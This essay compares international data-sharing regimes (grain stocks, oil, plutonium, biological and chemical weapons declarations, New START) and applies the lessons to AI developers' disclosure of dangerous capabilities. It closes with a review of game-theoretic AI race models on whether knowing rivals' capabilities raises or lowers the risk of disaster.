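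The *Monitor*'s tables also don't separate declared stocks from estimated ones, so a reader can't tell whether China has given AMIS a figure for its state reserves or FAO's analysts still estimate it. This is a serious omission in a pool meant to build confidence, and it would be easy to fix.

Other members besides China also fall short in their reporting. In 2022 an FAO committee was still calling on members to support AMIS by reporting on time. Even the most open contributors can stop reporting. A US government shutdown had disrupted important market reports by the time AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2025) for November came out, and its US column still showed figures from 12 September.

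The planners had modelled AMIS on the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), through which governments report monthly oil data. JODI has the same gap. *Progress of JODI in APEC*, from the Asia Pacific Energy Research Centre (APERC), notes that China leaves out closing stocks and changes in stocks, Malaysia leaves out closing stocks, and Indonesia leaves out closing stocks for crude oil and petroleum products. These governments, which have rather different politics, all report oil flows but not stocks, so the problem is wider than Chinese bureaucracy.

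JODI tries to embarrass participants that leave gaps in their data by publishing an assessment of each one, with smiley faces for regular submission, timeliness and completeness. To earn the face for completeness, a country must submit more than 90% of its data on production, demand and stock changes. Between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, the number of participants with a face for regular submission fell from 79 to 72, and the number with one for completeness fell from 62 to 56. The assessments did not stop the decline, though reporting might have fallen further without them.

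### Plutonium, germs, chemical weapons and warheads

Grain stocks are only mildly sensitive, because nobody can use wheat figures to plan an air strike. Four security regimes show how states respond when asked to declare more dangerous items.

States declare their civilian plutonium under 1997 guidelines that the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/549, which are a political commitment rather than a treaty. They report separated plutonium and estimate the plutonium still in spent reactor fuel. The reporting form lets them round holdings to the nearest 100 kg and list anything smaller than 50 kg only as below that amount, so Belgium's vague entries follow the rules, and China's last figure of 40.9 kg was more precise than required. China stopped reporting at about the time it began building a large fast reactor, a type that can run on plutonium and produce more of it. The timing suggests a motive, but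 China has not given a reason.

Japan, which reports its plutonium every year, also left about 640 kg out of its reports for two years, an omission that came to light in 2014. The plutonium was in unused fuel inside a reactor shut down after the Fukushima accident. Japanese officials said that fuel inside a reactor did not count as stored plutonium. This looks more like a disagreement over a definition than an attempt to hide anything.

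The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons altogether, so its members have no lawful stock to declare. In 1986 they agreed instead to exchange yearly returns, called confidence-building measures. The returns now cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease and any past weapons work. Nobody checks the returns, but a small UN unit in Geneva circulates them to all members and publishes each one if the member that filed it agrees. About half of the more than 180 members filed a return in a typical year of the early 2020s, a larger share than for most of the scheme's history.

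The most important omission was the Soviet Union's entire germ weapons programme. The country helped to found the Convention and filed returns from the start, while employing tens of thousands of people to develop and produce the weapons. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. Russia acknowledged an offensive programme in 1992, although the United States and Britain thought its account incomplete. The returns gave no warning, because a state can describe a weapons laboratory in the same terms as a vaccine laboratory. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats.

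After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States prepared to bomb Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid the strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visited the declared sites and confirmed that the stock was destroyed. But the declaration was seriously incomplete. From 2014 an OPCW team checked it against samples, documents and interviews, and Syria amended it many times as the team found traces of undeclared agents. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and settled seven. Investigators also concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin in 2017, after the declared stock was gone. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 let the inspectors back in, and the OPCW then said that more than a hundred further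 sites might have been connected with the chemical weapons programme.

New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, produced by far the most detailed data of the four. Twice a year, each side gave the other the number, type and location of its missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, with an identification number for each. It also notified the other side when one of them moved or changed status. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it, but the hosts could cover the warheads to hide what they looked like. By early 2023, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections. In the last full exchange, for September 2022, the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia declared 1,549, against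 a limit of 1,550.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty in February 2023, he complained that the West was helping Ukraine to strike Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. This is the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, although his government was also looking for ways to punish American support for Ukraine. The United States then stopped sending its own detailed data, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

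| Regime | What states declare | Who sees it | Verification | Participation | Later found missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIS | Production, use, trade and stocks of four crops | Public, as compiled totals | None; the secretariat reviews data quality | G20, Spain and eight others; many give no official stock figure | Unknown for China's state reserves; fraud at Zhoukou |
| INFCIRC/549 | Civilian plutonium | Public | None for the register itself; international inspectors safeguard part of the material | Nine states expected; China silent since its 2016 figure | About 640 kg in Japan |
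| Biological Weapons Convention returns | Laboratories, defence programmes, outbreaks, vaccine plants, past programmes | All members; public if the author agrees | None | About half of members in the early 2020s | The Soviet weapons programme |
| Syria's chemical declaration | Agents, precursors, munitions and sites | The OPCW and its member states; summaries are public | Inspections, sampling and interviews | One state, under threat of force | Agents, munitions and possibly more than 100 sites |
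| New START | Long-range missiles, launchers, bombers and deployed warheads | The other party; totals are public | Inspections until 2020, plus satellites | Both parties until 2023, then neither in full | No large hidden force known; disputes over converted launchers and bombers |

### What the usable data had in common

New START's figures were good enough for each government to use in planning its own forces. The plutonium figures are good enough to estimate the world total, except for China. The biological returns help identify which laboratories exist, but nobody could rely on them to rule out a weapons programme. Syria's declaration was useful for destroying what it listed, but it did not reliably show what else the country had.

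Inspection alone can't explain this ranking, because Syria faced far more intrusive inspection than any plutonium declarer and still lied. Inspection did affect how soon false declarations were discovered. The OPCW's team began finding the gaps in Syria's declaration within about a year, while Soviet returns stayed wrong until a defector and a change of government exposed them. The last column of the table is therefore a poor measure of honesty. A regime with inspectors will tend to have more known omissions than one without, and a short list for plutonium may partly reflect how little outsiders can check.

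New START also shows that two states can keep exchanging data for some time without on-site inspections. Both sides sent their figures for two and a half years after inspections stopped. Satellites still monitored the missile silos, and each side may have expected inspections to resume, so the exchange did not rest on trust alone. But it suggests that a data exchange can survive the loss of one means of detecting false declarations when others remain.

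Stocks are easier to declare well when the item is hard to confuse with anything else, as warships were between the world wars. A missile silo has one purpose, while the same fermenter can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. But the state must also be willing to make a good declaration. Grain is easy to recognise and weigh, yet China kept its stocks secret because of subsidies and politics.

Under New START, unlike most of the other arrangements, each side gave its data in exchange for the other's. When Russia stopped, the United States stopped too. Three of the other arrangements allow free riding. China can read the AMIS *Monitor* and the plutonium declarations of eight other states whether or not it contributes, and a member of the Biological Weapons Convention can read its neighbours' returns without filing one. Syria received no comparable data in return for its declaration, and the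 most it could gain was to avoid an attack. Once that danger had faded, admitting to more weapons would have brought it mostly trouble.

Reciprocity fits all five cases, but so do several other explanations. New START had only two parties, it was legally binding, it covered large items, and its parties had been inspecting each other's missiles since the late 1980s. Any of these features could account for the better data, and because they occur together, comparing this one case with the other four can't separate their effects. The transparency may also have existed before the treaty, since governments may agree to detailed exchanges mainly about weapons that their satellites can already see.

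Changes within a single regime are more informative, because most of the rules stay the same. China reported its plutonium to the same agency under the same guidelines for two decades, then stopped. Russia sent its missile data until its relations with the United States collapsed over Ukraine. In both cases the form, the unit and the recipients were unchanged, so the design of the register can't explain why the reports ended. What each state stood to gain or lose had changed. Design may still affect how much strain a regime can survive, but two breakdowns are too few to measure that effect.

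A sixth case distinguishes between at least two of these explanations. Since 1992 India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January, under an agreement not to attack them, and they kept doing so through the Kargil war of 1999. They do this without inspections, so a two-sided exchange can last for decades without them. But the lists are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether they are complete. The agreement also protects only the sites on the lists, which gives each country a reason to declare them that a grain ministry or a germ laboratory doesn't have.

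## How does withholding distort the pooled figures?

Withheld figures distort a pooled total more than forgotten ones do, because the errors they cause tend to go in the same direction. An official who forgets to send a plutonium report is as likely to forget when the stock is large as when it is small, but a developer may keep quiet about a test because the result was alarming. Statisticians describe figures that are missing because of their value as "missing not at random".

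Suppose nine grain holders have 10 units each and a tenth has 100, for a total of 190. Every year one report is missing, and the compilers fill the gap with the average of the other nine. If the missing report is random, it will be a small holder's in about nine years out of ten. The other reports then add up to 180 and average 20, so the compilers publish 200. In the remaining year the large holder's report is missing and they publish 100. Over ten years the published figures average (9 × 200 + 100) ÷ 10 = 190, which is correct, although each year's figure is wrong. But if the large holder never reports, the compilers publish 100 every year and the errors never cancel out.

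### A hidden stock

Compilers rarely know how much a silent holder has. Suppose nine holders declare 90 units in total, and compilers know only that the tenth has between 50 and 150. The true total is then between 140 and 240. If compilers assume the tenth holder has the average of the other nine, 10 units, they still get 100, which is 40 below the lowest possible total.

More reports from willing members don't fix this. Weekly reports or more careful weighing by the nine would only make the 90 more exact. If ten more holders with 10 units each joined, the total would lie between 240 and 340, a range just as wide as before. The error would be a smaller percentage of the total, but only because the pool would cover more grain.

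The pool can also show a change in the wrong direction. Suppose that by the next year declared stocks have fallen from 90 to 81, while the hidden stock has risen by 15. The true total is up by 6, but the declarations show a fall of 10%. Filling the gap with the average doesn't help, since the published figure still drops from 100 to 90. This could easily happen if the silent holder is buying from the others.

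### A missing warning

Now suppose that each developer has a 10% chance of having crossed some danger threshold. Developers that have crossed it report with probability 0.3, and the others report with probability 0.9. Among 1,000 such developers, the expected numbers are:

| | Report | Stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the threshold | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Did not cross it | 810 | 90 | 900 |
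| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Crossings make up 30 of the 840 reports received, or about 3.6%. The chance that a silent developer has crossed is 70 in 160, or about 44%. A regulator that knew only the 10% base rate would estimate the overall rate of crossings more accurately than one that took the reports at face value.

With ten times as many developers, the share of crossings among the reports would still be about 3.6%. It would vary less by chance, so the regulator would be more confident in a wrong number. If every harmless developer reported, the share would fall to 30 ÷ 930, or 3.2%, making the reports more misleading. But a regulator that kept track of which developers hadn't reported would learn more from their silence, because all 70 of them would have crossed the threshold.

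### China's grain

China keeps its grain stocks secret, mostly for domestic reasons. Going by the FAO forecasts that AMIS published in September 2026, it will hold about 45% of the world's wheat stocks, 50% of the maize and 49% of the rice at the end of the 2026/27 season. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) puts the shares at 44%, 59% and 56%.

Both organisations have had to revise their estimates heavily. The most dramatic revision followed a Chinese farm census, after which China's statistics bureau restated its past harvests in 2018. The restatement added 43 million tonnes, or 20%, to the 2017 maize crop alone, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 48/2018* (2018), from a research institute at Finland's central bank. USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2018) put the extra maize at 266 million tonnes over the eleven seasons from 2007/08. The bureau published no figures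 for maize consumption or stocks, so USDA had to decide how much of the extra maize people and animals had already consumed. It assigned roughly half to consumption and the rest to storage.

In one month, USDA's forecast of Chinese maize stocks for the end of the 2018/19 season rose from 58.5 to 207.5 million tonnes. The world forecast nearly doubled, from 159.4 to 307.5 million tonnes, while the forecast for stocks outside China fell by 0.8 million. The revision raised China's share of the world total from 37% to 67% without any grain having moved.

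All About Feed's *New China data* (2019) reproduces FAO's account of its own revision, made with AMIS and the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences. In April 2019 FAO raised its estimate of China's cereal stocks by 78 million tonnes to 422 million, which increased the world figure by almost 11% to 849 million. This increase was much smaller than USDA's, possibly because FAO had started from a higher estimate. FERN reported in 2015 that FAO's figure for Chinese maize stocks was already well above USDA's.

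Less than two years later FAO reversed much of the change. China had unexpectedly begun to import large amounts of maize, and its domestic prices stayed high. In February 2021 FAO cut its forecast of Chinese maize stocks by nearly 54 million tonnes, to about 139 million, in the briefing *World cereal production forecast raised but stocks now foreseen to fall sharply*, which the Ukrainian Grain Association reposted.

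| Date | Organisation | Grain | Estimate of China's stocks, million tonnes | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2001 | USDA | Wheat, maize and rice | 65.7 → 229.7 | An earlier census, official statements and steady exports |
| November 2018 | USDA | Maize | 58.5 → 207.5 | Restated harvests |
| April 2019 | FAO | All cereals | 344 → 422 | Restated harvests |
| February 2021 | FAO | Maize | about 193 → 139 | Unexpected imports and high prices |

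Because China kept its grain stocks secret, analysts had to estimate what was left by adding up a decade of harvests. The secrecy did not cause the errors in the harvest figures, but they would have mattered much less if China had published a reliable count of its stocks. Fraud in the state granaries makes it doubtful that any published count would have been reliable.

AMIS publishes totals with and without China, and the two can move in opposite directions. FAO's September forecast has world maize stocks rising by 1.2 million tonnes over the 2026/27 season, but falling by 4.4 million if China is excluded. Forecasters' estimates of China's maize stocks differ by far more than 1.2 million tonnes, so the forecast rise in the world total is well within the uncertainty about China's stocks.

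Leaving China out makes sense for some purposes. An analyst at AHDB Market Intelligence told FeedNavigator in *USDA revises US corn production and stocks, all change on China* (2018) that the 2018 revision showed why his organisation excluded China when it compared stocks with use. Traders seem to have agreed. Alberta Farmer Express' *U.S. grains* reports that Chicago maize futures dipped to $3.66 a bushel when the new figures came out but closed slightly up on the day, at about $3.74. It also reports that analysts considered most of China's grain unavailable to the world market. But a country that never sells its stocks can still affect everyone else when it runs short and starts buying, so the hidden figure matters even to people who never buy Chinese maize.

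### Bounds instead of a single figure

The simplest fix is to publish the range of totals consistent with the declarations. In the warning example, 30 of the 1,000 developers have reported a crossing and 160 are silent. The true rate is therefore between 3%, if none of the silent developers has crossed, and 19%, if all of them have. Calculating this range requires no assumption about why developers are silent, and the range contains the true rate of 10%.

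Even a wide range of estimates can be enough for a decision. According to a 2001 article from the USDA Economic Research Service, FAO suggested in 1983 that world grain reserves should be about 17–18% of yearly consumption. In the September 2026 forecasts, stocks of wheat, maize and rice together are about 33% of consumption. If China had no stocks, the rest of the world's would still equal about 17% of world consumption. So world stocks are close to the suggested minimum even on the most pessimistic assumption about China, and well above it if China has any large reserve. But the total doesn't show whether a country in need could buy the grain.

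A range for the number of developers that have crossed the threshold has natural limits, because anywhere from none to all of the silent developers may have crossed it. A range for stocks has only a natural lower limit, zero, so the upper limit has to come from outside knowledge, such as how much the holder could store. The highest and lowest estimates from different analysts are not reliable limits, because analysts who all start from the same Chinese harvest data can all make the same mistake. In the 2018 example, the revised estimate was more than three times the old one.

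### Outside estimates

Outsiders can narrow the range by estimating the missing figure themselves, but the USDA Economic Research Service article shows that the result can be rough. USDA had no direct data on China's stocks in 2001, so it estimated them from official statements, reserve policies and a few surveys. Farmers held much of the grain, but one Chinese estimate put their stocks at 90 million tonnes for 1995/96, while another survey implied 407 million at the start of 1997. USDA counted only a fifth of farm stocks because it expected farmers to eat or save the rest. A fifth is 18 million tonnes using the first figure and 81 million using the second, so the choice of survey alone could change the total by 63 million tonnes, almost as much as USDA's entire previous estimate of China's stocks.

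FAO also revised its figures that year because they no longer fitted China's behaviour. FAO's *Food Outlook* (2001) explains that subtracting Chinese use from supply would have left the country with less than 30 million tonnes. A government that short of grain should have rushed to refill its stores, but China kept exporting maize and rice, and its prices hardly rose. In 2020 FAO made the opposite error, thinking China had plenty of maize when China began buying it abroad. In both cases China had not disclosed its stocks, and its trade revealed the error only after the published figures had been wrong for some time.

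An estimate with the wrong level can still get the trend right. When FAO raised its figures for China in 2001, it compared the yearly changes in world stocks before and after the revision. In the six seasons it listed, no change shifted by more than 7 million tonnes, and no rise became a fall. FAO concluded that its past market analysis remained valid. It could not have said the same in 2021, when it found that China had been using up its maize much faster than earlier estimates indicated.

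All these estimates relied on something outsiders could observe, such as trade or prices. Large data centres also leave visible traces, but a test result that a developer keeps to itself may leave none until the model is in use.

### Publishing who did not report

A shared body can also publish the names of members that did not report. In the warning example, a regulator using that list to inspect the 160 silent developers can expect to find 70 that have crossed the threshold, compared with 16 if it inspects 160 developers at random.

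For this to work, the body needs a fixed list of who should report, and it must ask every member for a report, even those with nothing to declare. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a developer that files no report is harmless, hiding something, or not a member. Even with a complete list, the inspections would burden 90 developers that had done nothing dangerous.

Naming members that don't report can also change what they file. If silence triggers an inspection, a developer that has crossed the threshold may falsely file "nothing to report" instead. The published list of non-reporters then gets shorter, but the data get worse because the regulator can no longer treat that developer's silence as a clue. Naming non-reporters therefore works best when the regulator can also check some of the reports it receives.

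### False reassurance and honest members

An incomplete pool of data does the most harm when readers forget that it is incomplete. In December 2020 FAO was still forecasting world cereal stocks of about 866 million tonnes, including about 193 million tonnes of Chinese maize. FAO's *Food prices rise sharply in January* (2021) reports that international maize prices in January were 42% higher than a year earlier. Chinese purchases were one cause, along with lower American crop estimates and a temporary halt to export registrations in Argentina. An importing country that had put off buying because world stocks looked ample would have paid more as a result. Grain traders with their own survey teams were less likely to make this mistake than a small ministry that relied on the public total.

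The error can also cause false alarm. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, USDA's figures before the 2001 revision implied that China had little grain relative to its needs, although China showed no sign of planning large purchases. Hidden stocks can make world grain supplies look larger or smaller than they are, but withheld warnings about dangerous capabilities are more likely to make the pooled figures too reassuring, because the participants with the most alarming results usually have the most to lose by reporting them.

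Withholding can also discourage the members that still report. In the warning example, 30 developers have admitted to crossing the threshold, while another 70 have crossed it and kept quiet. If regulators and journalists pursue only the 30, reporting looks like a mistake. Suppose half of the 30 stop reporting for this reason. Crossings then make up 15 of 825 reports, or 1.8%, down from 3.6%. A regulator could easily mistake this drop for progress, though the danger hasn't changed.

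Evidence that real pools decay in this way is limited. The United States stopped sending missile data after Russia stopped, but that exchange had only two parties. Fewer countries have been reporting oil data to JODI regularly, although it isn't clear that other members' gaps are the reason. Grain is a counterexample, because the United States and India have kept publishing their stocks despite decades of Chinese secrecy. American farmers and traders use their government's crop reports whatever China does, so the reports would be worth producing even without a world total. An AI developer's warning to its competitors has fewer other uses, so developers may be more easily discouraged from giving one.

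## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make a race safer?

Honest and complete information sharing could still do harm if the participants are racing each other. A developer can slow down and test its model properly if it learns that its competitor is far behind, but it may skip the tests to stay ahead if it learns that the gap is only a few weeks.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of an AI race and concluded that the danger generally grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to races whose outcome depends partly on luck, and viewed disclosure more favourably.

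### Trading safety for speed

Two actors race to build a powerful technology. Each has a random capability *x*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow an actor down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both actors equally.

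μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 2, the most capable actor possible has an advantage of 2 over the least capable, while an actor gains only 1 by dropping every precaution.

Each actor values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − η. Here η stands for enmity. At η = 0 an actor doesn't mind who wins, and at η = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Actor 1's expected payoff is

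*s*₁*P*₁ + (1 − η)*s*₂*P*₂,

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two actors' chances of winning. In the original model, the actor with the better performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead use

*P*₁ = exp(*mk*₁) ÷ [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 6 a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. When *m* is extremely large, the slightest lead is enough.

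### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

The effects of disclosure are easiest to calculate when the better performer always wins. Suppose two fierce rivals, with η = 0.9, know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the laggard has to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. The laggard has no reason to lower its safety further if (1 − η)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which is true for any *s* up to Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses Δ/η, or 1 if that is smaller.

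If capabilities are private, each actor knows only its own when it chooses how careful to be. A highly capable actor will probably win anyway, so it can take more precautions. In equilibrium, its level of precaution is *x*/(1 + η), again up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the benefit of a slightly better chance of winning exactly equals the harm from the extra risk of disaster that comes with taking fewer precautions.

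Suppose μ is 2 and the leader has a capability of 1.6. If capabilities are private, the leader's safety is 1.6 ÷ 1.9, or 0.84, which leaves a 16% risk of disaster whatever the rival's capability. If capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the two. With a rival at 0.6, the gap of 1 is wide enough for complete safety, with no risk of disaster. With a rival at 1.5, the gap is only 0.1, so the leader's safety drops to 0.11 and the risk rises to 89%.

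The overall risk is the average risk over every possible pair of capabilities. With public capabilities it is η/μ − η²/(3μ²), provided μ is at least η. With private capabilities it is (1 + η)²/(3μ²) if μ is at least 1 + η, and 1 − 2μ/[3(1 + η)] if μ is smaller. The table gives the results for η = 0.9, along with the case in which neither actor knows even its own capability.

| μ | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
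|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

At μ = 2, the winner takes less than full precautions in about 70% of races when capabilities are publicly known, compared with 90% when they are private. But the average risk in those races is higher, at 55% compared with 33%.

Disclosure does slightly more good than harm when μ is below about 1.44 and becomes increasingly harmful above that. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when capabilities are private, a winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak actor wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, a winner takes big risks whenever its rival is close, which can happen at any level of capability. As μ grows, the two actors become much less likely to both be weak than to be close. Reducing enmity widens the range of μ over which disclosure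 makes the race safer, and at η = 0.5 the break-even value rises to about 1.67.

Ignorance is safest throughout the table, but it is hardly an option now. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were ignorant of their own capabilities, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies that now sell models and test them for dangerous capabilities know much more about their own capabilities.

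*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to AI companies and notes that each actor has an equal chance of winning before they learn their capabilities. Both would therefore agree in advance to whichever disclosure rule is safer on average. Agreeing is harder once they know their own capabilities, because both gain from disclosure if the gap is wide and lose if it is narrow, and they can't tell which until they have disclosed.

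### How luck changes the result

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. In their plot for μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness, *m*, is below 6. As *m* approaches zero, nobody cuts corners, because doing so barely improves the odds of winning.

Luck has a stronger effect when capabilities are public because the leader cuts safety only as much as it must to stay ahead, which leaves the two performances almost level. A little luck then turns the leader's certain win into a nearly even chance. The leader gains less by cutting corners, so it takes more care, and the laggard responds by doing the same. When capabilities are private, the two performances are usually further apart, so a little luck changes less.

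The crossing point of 6 applies only to this choice of μ and η. Because 1.44 is also the break-even value in the table, the disadvantage of public knowledge has almost vanished again by the point where the better performer always wins. With μ at 2, a disadvantage of about eight percentage points would remain.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become more certain of what their work will produce, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily to build one. It was also at war by then, so greater certainty was only one reason for the spending.

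In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about language models, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly supporting a slower pace of development, which suggests they expected important results much sooner. If developers can now predict what a larger investment will buy, AI races may have become more decisive, which would weaken the case for telling rivals about capabilities.

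### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases, one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private knowledge. They use the missile gap of the late 1950s to show the danger of secrecy when the gap seems wide. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were mass-producing intercontinental missiles, but he didn't back up the claim. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

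This case doesn't fit the model very well. The Americans thought they were far behind, and in the public version of the model a laggard who believes that competes less. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that the Soviet lead was never credibly disclosed, so the Americans behaved like a weak actor in the private version. But the United States kept building even after it learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

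Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of a narrow gap that becomes public. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957. He then sped it up, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later. The case is good evidence that news of a close rival can accelerate a race, but weaker evidence that it adds danger, since Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race was probably less risky overall than many other technology races.

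South Africa's nuclear programme is weak evidence that secrecy can prevent a race between close rivals. The country secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, and no rival raced in response. But the superpowers were far ahead of it, and its neighbours would have had little ability to build their own weapons even if they had known.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of restraint where everyone knows there is a wide gap in capabilities. Most states have stayed out of the nuclear weapons race under the treaty. The size of the gap may be one reason, but these states also receive civilian nuclear technology and risk punishment if they cheat.

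The four cases were chosen to match the theory, so they can't show how often it is right. But they suggest that disclosure alarms rivals more reliably than it calms them. The Manhattan Project also fits this pattern. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

An experiment gives some further reason to doubt that falling behind makes people careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, those who were behind tended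 to choose unsafe development more often, and those who were ahead less often. Participants were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so.

These findings come from exploratory analysis done after the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. The effect of race position was also fragile, and it was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis. A setback hurt only the person who took the risk. Everyone could see the state of the race, so the experiment doesn't compare disclosure with secrecy. It does suggest that competitors who are behind but can still catch up may gamble when they learn their position.

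*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar result in theory. When rivals are very hostile, a laggard fairly close to the leader is willing to take risks, and the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, an exact tie is the most dangerous situation.

### Rivals who can respond over time

The actors in the simple model have fixed capabilities and choose a level of safety only once. AI companies keep improving their systems and watching each other, so they can reward a rival for restraint or punish it for rushing.

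Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. Both firms can stay safe by moving only as fast as safety research. Each firm keeps to this pace because it knows that if it rushes, its rival will rush too.

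Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose doing safety research halves a firm's speed, and its new models stay hidden for six months. A firm that cheats can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. It keeps that lead even if the rival responds by racing at full speed.

How much the delay matters depends on the risk of disaster. If disaster is unlikely enough, the firms race regardless of what they can see. If it is likely enough, they can hold back even when new models stay hidden for a long time. Between these extremes, restraint is possible only if the delay is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside companies and track their unreleased models, and suggest METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, for this role.

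Even complete transparency only makes restraint possible, because an all-out race can remain an equilibrium too. But making restraint possible is a strong argument for disclosure, and the simple model leaves it out. Restraint also requires less information than publishing capability scores reveals. To keep to the agreement, a firm needs to know whether its rival has exceeded the agreed pace, but not how the rival's model performs on every test.

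Rivals could also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue a particular kind of technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear states similarly help others with civilian nuclear power in exchange for a promise not to build weapons.

If the leader offered to pay the laggard to stay out of the race, a laggard that foresaw that the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch would refuse. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise without requiring either side to monitor the other perfectly.

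Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of winning are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. A leader very far ahead has little to fear from the laggard and so little reason to share, while a laggard that has almost caught up has a good chance of winning and would give up a lot by stopping. The two sides therefore need to know at least roughly how wide the gap is before they can make a deal. The pact also depends on the leader having discoveries that are useful to the laggard but don't help with the forbidden technology. These may be hard to find in AI, where the same advance can improve both a medical assistant and a hacking tool.

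### More than two rivals, and knowledge on one side

Adding teams to the race raises the risk and can change how public and private knowledge compare. In Armstrong and colleagues' model for any number of teams, with μ = 2 and η = 0.9, the risk of disaster with two teams is 38% if capabilities are public and 30% if they are private. With five teams, the risk is about 64% in both cases, so secrecy no longer reduces it, although it would if μ were larger.

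The basic model also assumes that the loser never uses its technology, but a company that comes second usually still releases its AI system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, the risk goes up under all three information conditions. Each actor then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer.

Both models assume that either everyone knows the rival's capability or nobody does, and that nobody can lie about it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common events. A thief may know its rival's position while the rival knows nothing of the thief's, and neither model covers that case. A leader could also exaggerate a narrow lead to discourage its rival, or a laggard could hide how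 far behind it is. Participants have many other reasons to withhold or distort their figures, so the "public" column of the table describes a condition that few registers have achieved.

The simulation study also recommends compulsory transparency, if necessary only towards government officials. The race models are compatible with this, because the harm in them comes from rivals learning about each other. A government that keeps the figures confidential could use them to set safety rules without telling a company that its competitor is close behind. Publishing or leaking the figures would bring back the risks of a narrow gap.

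### Sharing safety methods instead of capability levels

Actors in the model can disclose only how capable they are. Real developers can also share ways to make an AI system safer, and a small change to the model shows that this may have a very different effect.

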